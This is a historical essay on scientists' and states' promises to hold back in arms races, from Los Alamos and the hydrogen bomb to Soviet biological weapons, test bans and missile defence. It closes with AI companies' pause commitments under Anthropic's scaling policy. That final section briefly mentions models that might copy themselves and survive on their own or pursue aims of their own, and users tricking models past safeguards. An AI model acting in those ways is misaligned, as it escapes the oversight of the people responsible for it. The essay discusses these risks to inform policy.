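These were the scientists with a social conscience, whom Rotblat considered a minority. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was recalling conversations from 40 years earlier, and as the man who left, he was not a neutral judge. But he also admitted that, since he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

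Some of Rotblat's colleagues may not have known what he knew. Wilson said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* that people at Los Alamos understood at the end of the war in Europe that the German bomb effort had failed. That could explain why they stayed over the winter, but not why they stayed for the ten weeks between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the first bomb test in July, when everyone knew that Hitler would never have a bomb.

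Wilson had already tried to raise the question. Some time between January and April 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" ("gadget" was the scientists' name for the bomb). J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held it anyway, and about 20 people came to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer came too and dominated the discussion, pointing out that the founding conference of the United Nations would soon open in San Francisco. The group agreed to finish the bomb because they thought that diplomats should not design the peace without knowing about atomic weapons, and that the army might keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it first.

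The argument had some merit, but it had nothing to do with why most of them had come. Wilson himself called it a rationalisation. When the German threat disappeared, the group found another reason to do the same work, and the man who persuaded them was responsible for getting it done. The pace also mattered. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

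Wilson came to regret it. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) collects several of his remarks. He said he had thought "we were fighting the Nazis, not the Japanese particularly". Looking back on Germany's defeat, he liked to think that "I would have walked away from Los Alamos at that time". After the war he refused all secret work.

Many others left Los Alamos once the war was over. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division during the war, wrote in his 1954 essay *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* that the division shrank from more than 30 scientists to eight in 1946. Those who left felt that they had done their duty, and they wanted to return to teaching and pure science. Scientists could leave, then, but hardly anyone left alone before the war ended on the ground that Germany had dropped out of the race.

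### The Chicago scientists in 1945

The end of the German threat changed what scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago said about using the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make international control harder, and it proposed demonstrating the bomb first. That month, a panel of senior scientists advising the government, which included Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered a demonstration but could think of none likely to end the war. The panel saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (quoted in Ptak, 2008).

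On 17 July Szilard and 69 others signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on America, but "with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". They asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They argued that America's lead "brings with it the obligation of restraint", and that breaking this obligation would weaken its moral position when it tried to bring atomic weapons under control. People who argue for racing draw almost the opposite conclusion from a lead, that it should be protected.

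Szilard wanted his petition to put scientists on record against the bombing, though he did not expect to stop it, according to a signer's memoir hosted by Indiana University. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History recounts that Oppenheimer talked Teller out of signing, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure, and that Groves tried to keep the petition from President Truman. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who defended the bombing, explained such appeals less charitably. In the San Diego Reader's *Scientists look back on the bomb 40 years later*, he said that refugees from the Nazis knew nobody fighting in the Pacific and "began to get cold feet" once Germany had surrendered. If he was right, that is evidence that they had sincerely believed they were in a race with Germany, since they had agreed to build a bomb because of Germany and saw no such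 justification for dropping it on Japan.

Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, also asked the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, to poll the staff. Section chiefs showed five options to some members of their groups, who each put the number of their choice in an envelope. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff he polled.

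| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
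| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have used these figures to support opposite conclusions, as Ptak remarks in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Take the Same Ethics Poll*. The first three options add up to 87% who would accept full military use, at least if Japan refused to surrender after a demonstration, while the last four add up to 85% who rejected simply using the bomb in the most effective way.

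Much of the dispute depends on what "military demonstration in Japan" meant in option 2. If it meant an attack on a military target, 61% were willing to strike Japan without a harmless demonstration first. If it meant a harmless display, 83% wanted one, either before an attack or instead of it. The phrase "full use" suggests that the demonstration would itself be a limited use, but the voters had no chance to ask. The poll shows that most of them wanted Japan to have some kind of warning, but not how many would have opposed the attack on Hiroshima.

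None of the options was to stop work, and the closest, option 5, received three votes. Scientists who had lost their original reason for building the bomb were far more willing to propose limits on its use than to question whether they should finish it.

### The committee that said no

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. American intelligence, which had overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb, underestimated the Soviet Union's, and Houghton describes the agencies' shock at discovering the test. Groves had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need 15 or 20 years, while Bethe and a colleague had publicly estimated about five.

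Teller and Lewis Strauss wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then called the "super", which would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out programme. They met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight present endorsed one.

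The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined effort to build the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. But it saw no limit to the weapon's power, since adding more deuterium would always make a bigger explosion, and it saw no use for the weapon that would spare civilians. In the same report, the members recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and suggested that America should be producing more fissionable material, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general.

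They agreed that the United States should promise not to build the super, but not on the form of the promise.

| | Majority (six members) | Fermi and Isidor Rabi |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Never produce the weapon | Start no programme, and invite other countries to pledge the same |
| Type | Unilateral | Conditional on the Soviet response |
| Main moral claim | It might become "a weapon of genocide" | It is "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" |
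| How America would discover a Soviet weapon | Not discussed | By physical signs of a test |
| Answer to a Soviet weapon | America's stock of atomic bombs | America's stock of atomic bombs |

Both groups took the Soviet threat seriously but denied that it settled whether America should build the hydrogen bomb. The majority argued that building it would not deter the Russians from developing their own, and that if they ever used one, atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reprisal. On this view, America could lose the race and remain safe. By holding back, it would also set an example and put "some limitations on the totality of war". Fermi and Rabi relied more on persuading the Soviets to hold back too. Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test, so the two sides could keep a pledge not to build one without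 needing inspectors. Fermi and Rabi did not say what America should do if the Soviets refused.

The majority called its commitment unqualified in the 1949 text, but the promise may have been less absolute than that. Under questioning in 1954, Oppenheimer admitted that the majority had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. But he also said, in an exchange printed in Time's *National Affairs*, that the members had told the commission that theirs "could not be an unqualified and permanent opposition". He was then defending his security clearance against suspicions that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so he had good reason to make his earlier position sound flexible.

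Not everyone who had urged restraint in 1945 did so again in 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb. Seaborg had been a member of the Franck committee and was now on the General Advisory Committee, but he was in Europe when it met to discuss the hydrogen bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, Bethe recalled that Seaborg sent a letter saying, in effect, that America could not avoid developing the weapon.

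### Truman's decision and Bethe's change of mind

In January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Almost at the same time, the public learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, had spied for the Soviet Union. Truman ordered an all-out programme about six weeks later. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) quotes Teller's view that Fuchs had "an important influence" on the decision. It also reports that Bethe dismissed as nonsense the popular story that Fuchs gave the Soviets useful secrets about the hydrogen bomb and America barely beat them to it.

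Bethe had by then refused to take part. Teller had asked him in October 1949 to return to Los Alamos full-time, and he had declined after talking to friends. When the advisory committee called him as a technical witness, he volunteered his opinion that America should not build the weapon. Two weeks after Truman's announcement, he wrote to Gordon Dean of the Atomic Energy Commission that developing it was morally wrong and unwise for national security, and that "I can not in good conscience work on this weapon" (quoted in Wellerstein 2012, *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*). This safety commitment was as clear as any made by a scientist in this history, and Bethe made it knowing that the Soviet Union already had the atomic bomb.

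Bethe's refusal lasted less than a year. He agreed to join the project when the Korean War broke out in June 1950, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hans A. Bethe*. He gave several reasons for joining over the years.

| When he gave it | What he was explaining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 1950 | Refusing | The weapon was wrong and would make America less safe |
| 1954 | Joining in summer 1950 | He hoped to prove the weapon impossible, which would protect both sides |
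| 1954 | Staying after spring 1951 | The weapon now looked possible, so America should have it first |
| Later | Taking part at all | Someone else would have done it, and he might be "a force for disarmament" from inside |

Bethe gave the second and third reasons under oath in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. The Arms Control Association quotes the last one, along with his remark that "sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist".

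Bethe's reason for joining was genuine, since a proof that no design could work would have served the same purpose as the refusal. In 1950, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam showed that Teller's design would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and Bethe was happy to see it fail. But between January and May 1951, Teller and Ulam found a new design that nearly everyone who understood it found convincing. Bethe then led the theoretical work on the weapon.

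That last step came from Bethe's reasoning that if Americans could build the weapon, the Soviets "could and would do it, too", not from new intelligence about the Soviet Union. When every advance at home is treated as evidence of an advance abroad, the belief in a race becomes very hard to disprove. This reasoning can also be mistaken. In the 1982 interview, the historian Martin Sherwin pointed out that the Germans had worked on the atomic bomb for years without getting far, and Bethe agreed that this was important. He recalled telling Congress in about 1954 that nobody could predict when the Soviets would have the crucial idea, which might take them a day or 20 years.

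According to Physics Today's *Hans in War and Peace*, Bethe had similarly resisted joining the atomic bomb project for months during the war because he thought it could not produce a weapon in time, but he changed his mind after seeing Fermi's work. Both times, he changed course because he learned that the weapon would probably work.

Bethe never accepted that America had needed to start its hydrogen bomb programme. His 1954 essay considered the worst case, in which only the Soviets had built the weapon. He used published figures, which he would neither confirm nor deny, that gave the Soviet bomb a force of one megaton. America could have answered with 1,000 atomic bombs of half a megaton each, which he thought "quite a good position". He also still favoured Fermi and Rabi's plan for a pledge. He argued that a secret test would have exposed the Soviets if they had accepted the pledge and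 broken it, and that American scientists would have joined the programme with more enthusiasm if the Soviets had refused.

Nobody made the offer, so nobody knows what the Soviets would have said. Their programme had begun by 1949, if not earlier, according to a later editor's note to Bethe's essay, so Bethe oversimplified when he argued that Truman's announcement of the American programme left them no choice but to follow. The majority's example would have had to stop work already under way. But the Soviets did not test a true hydrogen bomb until late 1955, three years after the Americans. A British scientist's theory was that they had got the idea from radioactive debris of the 1952 American test, and Bethe found this plausible. If so, the leader's haste helped its rival, although Bethe admitted that he did not know.

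Most weapons scientists did not share his reluctance. When Bethe visited Los Alamos in April 1950 and tried to defend the advisory committee's view, almost everyone at the laboratory was hostile, and work there was already moving at high speed. Many scientists who had left after the war had become willing to do weapons work again, at least part-time, once the Soviets rejected international control of atomic energy.

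In September 1952 Bethe urged Dean to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test, planned for 1 November, until after that month's presidential election. He feared that politicians would use a successful test in their campaigns and lead voters to think America was invincible. He wrote that waiting two weeks or a month would have an "almost unnoticeable" effect on the programme. The test still took place on 1 November.

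Bethe concluded in 1954 that "once one is engaged in a race, one clearly must endeavor to win ...", and added that one can try to prevent the race itself. In 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he called on scientists in every country to stop developing nuclear weapons. According to Briggle in *Bethe, Hans*, he believed a new political era had made further development unnecessary. Bethe, then 89, had himself refused such work for only a few months in 1950.

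## Biological weapons, nuclear tests and missile defence

Fermi and Rabi wanted to offer the Soviet Union a pledge that each side could check from a distance, but nobody made the offer. Later in the Cold War, governments and scientists did promise to hold back, in different ways. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own, then joined a treaty that had no inspectors. The nuclear powers stopped testing by informal agreement, started again, and then signed a ban that was hard to break in secret. American physicists and engineers individually promised to refuse money for missile defence.

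### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons, including those it already had. By 1972 the country had destroyed its stocks, with journalists watching, and handed most of Camp Detrick, its main biological weapons laboratory, to the National Cancer Institute.

Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed the treaty that became the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. They removed on-site inspection and a ban on research from the British draft, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Both countries signed in April 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975.

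The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, so its plan to break the treaty was already under way when it signed.

### What the KGB told Soviet scientists

The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave scientists who joined the expanded programme a reason to do forbidden work. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes interviews with former scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had to attend KGB briefings. The officers said that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were slanted and appealed crudely to patriotism.

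Ken Alibek was a Kazakh army doctor who rose to be second in command of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation at the centre of the new Soviet biological weapons programme. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) recounts how a KGB officer told him in 1975 that a treaty banned the work and that America had signed it too, but "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek answered that he believed so as well. School and the army had taught him that the capitalist world wanted to destroy his country. The conversation took five minutes, and no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

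Others say that nobody told them about the treaty. In a presentation for a research centre at the University of Maryland, CISSM (2013), Leitenberg said that scientists at military institutes heard about the treaty and American cheating together, while Biopreparat's scientists claimed to have heard only about the cheating. The KGB never showed them any evidence of it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, said he did not know for a long time that his work broke the treaty, according to The Guardian (2001). Pravda, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles that say what it forbids.

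These claims are convenient for the people who make them, and Alibek's story shows that at least one Biopreparat recruit heard of the treaty. But secrecy probably did keep many employees from knowing what they were part of. The programme had one cover story about civilian research and another, for people with more access, about defence against germ warfare. At Vector, a virus research institute, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance for offensive work. Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who helped to direct the programme's research, rejected pleas of ignorance, saying that only someone very naive could fail to understand what the work was for.

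In *Return to Obolensk*, a chapter by his co-author Wendy Orent, Domaradskij says that he joined because he wanted to "do science", and that he thought of himself as making "strains, not weapons". He does not give America as a reason. He had begun to think about the morality of the work, but the thoughts didn't keep him awake. Like many of the scientists at Los Alamos, he could do the work out of curiosity, whatever he believed about the rival.

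### How America fed the belief

The FBI and the US Army were partly responsible for the story that America was cheating. From 1965 they ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent claim that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its own programme.

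Researchers disagree about whether the false messages had any effect. In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the operation "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he saw never mentioned it, and none of the people he interviewed had heard of it. But the papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The two conclusions are also about slightly different things, since false reports could have increased the output of one weapon without causing the whole programme.

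Alibek could check for himself in December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation inspecting American sites. His chief, General Yuri Kalinin, had told him to bring back evidence that the Americans were making weapons, according to The New York Review of Books. At Fort Detrick a colonel put his finger into a suspicious grey powder, tasted it and found it was road salt. In Arkansas another officer stopped the bus to climb a water tower. Alibek noticed that the tanks for treating contaminated waste stood in dust, near a notebook dated 1973. He had met two anthrax specialists at Fort Detrick, while his own side had about two thousand.

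Alibek had believed that the American programme was still running, but the inspection convinced him that it was over. It couldn't convince his military colleagues, whose positions depended on the belief that the programme continued. Kalinin then attached a summary to the delegation's report saying that what the delegation had seen proved the programme still existed, and Alibek resigned.

Some of Alibek's other claims are doubtful. He describes plans to put anthrax on SS-18 missiles that could reach American cities, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. His account of the KGB's message is more reliable, because it agrees with the interviews that Zilinskas describes.

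### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, when hardly any other country had one, so fear of America cannot explain its origin. By the late 1980s it employed more than 60,000 people, according to Alibek. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

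Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, was the man most responsible for the expansion. Soviet genetics fell far behind under Stalin and Khrushchev, who backed a crank theory of heredity, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. Zilinskas thinks he probably got it by arguing that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new diseases. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though the remark may be apocryphal.

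His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who already ran the military's biological programme. Smirnov had to answer officers who thought biological weapons were pointless in a country with nuclear ones. According to Zilinskas, he probably told them that America had only pretended to stop and had moved the work into companies and universities. Inactivity at the old sites then counted as a sign of concealment. Officers outside the intelligence services could not disprove the claim, and military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength to help generals win funding.

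Soviet planners may also have wanted biological weapons because they believed that the United States really had given them up. CISSM lists the chance of gaining a unilateral advantage among the motives, which would require that belief. Alibek came to think that the most senior officials had always known the Americans had stopped, and had kept up the story of an American programme to give people like him "a sense of urgency". Zilinskas also thinks that intelligence chiefs must have known. Most of this is inference, because the documents on the decision remain secret. But on this evidence, the belief in an American programme did more to recruit scientists and win over sceptical officers than to make the leadership want the weapons.

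The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet biological weapons programme continued undisturbed for years. In November 1986, after talks on a chemical weapons treaty had raised the prospect of foreign visits to Soviet sites, the Politburo began discussing whether to destroy its stocks, though it still planned to keep the research. Russia admitted the violation in 1992, but three military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders.

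### Why American restraint lasted

The United States kept its promise to give up biological weapons, but its leaders lost little that they wanted. Nixon's advisers had convinced him that the weapons were impractical. His order, contained in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept enough of them to retaliate. The United States also had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

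That judgement was about what the weapons added to an arsenal like America's. Many people later took it to mean that the weapons didn't work, and so assumed that the Russians would not bother with them. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who debriefed Pasechnik, told PBS that this was a myth.

Another argument for stopping held regardless of what the Soviet Union did. In September 1969 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that American research would pioneer a technology that would leak and be copied. In support of this, Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Soviet Union apparently copied American bomblets from carelessly published reports. If rivals can learn from a leader's work, as AI developers can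 by distilling a leading model, then having a close rival is a reason to stop.

For two decades after the promise, the Americans had no strong belief that they were in a race. Western intelligence agencies suspected a Soviet programme and asked about a deadly 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, but could prove nothing. In October 1989 Pasechnik defected and described a programme far beyond anything the United States had built. The Americans now had good evidence that a rival was well ahead, but they did not restart their own programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, they and the British pressed Soviet leaders as many as 15 times to close the Soviet one.

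The United States kept its promise after discovering that the Soviet Union had cheated, but conditions made this unusually easy. Restarting would have been hard by then. About 2,200 American researchers and technicians had lost their jobs after 1969, so no large laboratory remained to argue that the Soviet threat required its work. The Soviet Union was also falling apart, which made the threat less frightening than it would have been ten years earlier.

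### The test moratorium of 1958

Stopping nuclear tests was a greater sacrifice for both sides, because weapons designers depended on them. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series, announced that it would stop testing but might start again if the United States and Britain carried on. Both carried on, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. Meanwhile President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva, provided that the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, and after that none of the three tested for almost three years.

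The moratorium was based on separate announcements, with no treaty or inspectors. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. At the end of that year Eisenhower let the American promise expire. He said the United States was free to test again but would give notice first.

Each side suspected the other of using the pause to get ahead. Edward Teller and other American weapons scientists warned that the Soviet Union could be testing secretly underground, where a small explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake. In the summer of 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised President Kennedy that secret Soviet tests were possible, but that nobody had evidence of any and America had no urgent need to resume testing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had better grounds for feeling behind, because the United States was in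 fact ahead in missiles. He was also confronting the West over Berlin.

Both sides prepared to resume nuclear testing. Scientists at Los Alamos carried out experiments that released only a trace of nuclear energy and that the American government did not count as tests, and engineers kept tunnels in Nevada available for testing. The Soviet preparations were much larger. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of leading weapons scientists that testing would resume in the autumn.

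Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, objected to new tests. He had calculated that fallout from testing would eventually kill about 10,000 people for every megaton exploded. But in the note he recalled passing to Khrushchev at the meeting, according to his memoirs, he argued instead that new tests would help the Americans more than the Soviet Union and would endanger the Geneva talks. Khrushchev answered him at dinner in front of the other guests. He said that scientists should make bombs and leave politics to the politicians, and that the Soviet Union had to negotiate from strength because its opponents understood nothing else.

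Sakharov agreed with Khrushchev that the two countries were competing but drew the opposite conclusion. After losing the argument, he went back to work on a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested on 30 October. In 1962, two Soviet laboratories had built similar bombs, and the rivalry between them was enough to lead to tests of both. Sakharov thought the second test would kill people for no military gain and tried to prevent it, but again he failed.

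The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded the first bomb of the new series on 1 September. It had carried out more than 50 tests by early November. It blamed Western threats over Berlin and tests by France, which had exploded its first bomb in February 1960. France was a Western power, so under the terms of the Soviet promise of 1959, its tests had perhaps freed the Soviet Union to resume. But the Soviet Union had waited 18 months after the first French test, which suggests that the French tests were more an excuse than a reason.

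Kennedy ordered new underground tests within days, and the first took place on 15 September. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962, partly because its preparations had lapsed. In a speech that March, Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, and he resolved "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". A secretive state can stay ready to break a promise more easily than an open one, so the open state risks more by trusting an informal agreement.

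### The 1963 treaty

The next agreement covered only the tests that each side could detect for itself. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far outside the country responsible, which is how the Americans discovered the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. Underground tests were harder to verify. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Any party could withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

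The belief that the United States was in a race had not gone away. Teller told the Senate that the treaty would weaken American security, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only on the condition that the country test vigorously underground, maintain its weapons laboratories and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. Kennedy agreed to these conditions, which left plenty of work for the people who most feared falling behind.

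None of the three original parties to the treaty tested in the atmosphere again. There were smaller lapses. In January 1965, for example, a Soviet underground explosion sent debris beyond the country's borders and the United States complained, but both stayed in the treaty. France and China never signed, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

The 1963 test ban treaty lasted partly because cheating would have been visible and partly because it allowed the competition to continue. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. The treaty sharply reduced fallout, one of its main purposes, but did little to slow the development of new warheads. Its durability is therefore poor evidence that a ban on developing weapons would have held, even with equally good detection.

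### Refusing money for missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, a research programme on lasers, interceptors and other ways to shoot down missiles. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating pledges not to seek or accept SDI money. Signatories declared that a shield that could protect the American population was not technically feasible and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race.

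By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed the unilateral pledge. Some 3,700 of them were professors and senior researchers, and the rest were mostly graduate students. The signatories included 57% of the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

The government responded by citing the Soviet threat. In October 1985 the Defense and State Departments reported that the Soviet Union had long been working on its own missile defences, and officials put the number of Soviet scientists and engineers working on laser weapons at more than 10,000. The Soviet programme was real, but its results fell well short of the American descriptions. When American scientists and members of Congress visited the laser site at Sary Shagan in 1989, they found equipment far too weak to be the weapon the Pentagon had portrayed.

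The signatories thought that a missile defence would not work, so they had little reason to fear that the Soviet Union would build one first. Because they did not accept that losing this race would be a disaster, they could believe everything the government said about Soviet spending and still refuse to take part.

Nobody seems to have checked systematically how many signatories kept the pledge. No one monitored compliance, though the signatures were public and colleagues could have noticed a signatory taking SDI money. Many signatories also had little to lose by keeping it, since most academic physicists lived on grants from civilian agencies. Those in fields such as optics and electronics had more to lose, because the military paid for more of the research. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, added to that risk in 1986 by saying that he had no wish to fund scientists who publicly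 rejected the department's aims.

In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day, because he was convinced that nobody could write trustworthy software for the system. He had long advised the US Navy and had no objection to military work as such.

The pledge had little visible effect on the programme's access to researchers. Officials said they received far more proposals from universities than they could fund, and most of the money went to defence contractors and government laboratories anyway. Spending rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987. Congress did give Reagan much less than he requested, and the signatures helped opponents in Congress argue that leading physicists considered the shield unworkable. But budget deficits, arms control and doubts about the technology also gave Congress reasons to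 limit spending, so the pledge's contribution is impossible to measure. The programme continued under its original name until 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

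## AI companies' promises to pause for safety

Most of the physicists who refused missile defence money did not need it. An AI company that stops training models gives up its next product and perhaps its place among the leading companies, so a promise to pause is much harder to keep. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made looser promises, and both can now set them aside depending on what other companies do.

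### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger safeguards required at each level. It based the system on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Security against theft had to be ready before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, and protections against misuse had to be ready before anyone used it. If Anthropic's ability to build models grew faster than its ability to meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

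Anthropic also planned to detect when a model was nearing a dangerous level. It would test a model every three months and whenever its *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to trigger a warning while the model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level, so that a model that just missed the warning at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level. If a warning came and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, the company would resume training only after defining the next level and putting that level's security in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

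Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It set a model's level by how much danger the model added to the world, so better defences against biological weapons could lower the level. But it ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as a reason to lower it. The fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

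Anthropic's one exception for rivals was for an extreme emergency. The company could imagine loosening its rules substantially if "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was building AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and if AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case in public as far as possible. A rival state would not have met this test just by being close, or even ahead.

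Anthropic's promise to pause allowed only a narrow exception. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government, says Anthropic was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and describes the promise to pause as perhaps its most notable part.

### How the exit widened

The second version of Anthropic's safety policy, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Under a footnote also in version 2.1, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

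*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund (2026), describes how Anthropic widened the exception to its safety commitments. The 2023 policy allowed the company to relax them only in an extreme emergency, such as one caused by a clearly bad actor, and required it to consult governments. The 2024 version dropped these conditions and, for the first time, let Anthropic cite another company's dangerous model as a reason.

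Anthropic loosened two other promises in the spring of 2025, just before its models first needed ASL-3 safeguards. In 2023 it had promised to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, so that it would always have a defined point at which to stop. It dropped that promise in March 2025 as needlessly complex, although it added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get around the safeguards by tricking the model than to obtain a copy stolen by an employee. Anthropic did not mention a rival in either explanation. Both explanations may be right, but the timing shows that a company can find good reasons to relax a rule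 just before it would have to follow it, whether or not it is thinking about a race.

Later that month Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that its new model was dangerous, but under its policy it was enough that it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards were ready, so it did not need to pause. Anthropic (2026) later judged that it had put them in place alone at reasonable cost, and said the policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

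### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved many of its former promises to the industry recommendations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a more dangerous model | Pause | No general duty to pause |
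| Security against theft by capable states | Expected at higher levels, but never clearly defined | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic promises research projects on security |
| A model can do the work of a junior AI researcher | Anthropic must show how it has dealt with the risk that the model pursues aims of its own | This threshold no longer exists |
| Published assessments | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A report every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones |
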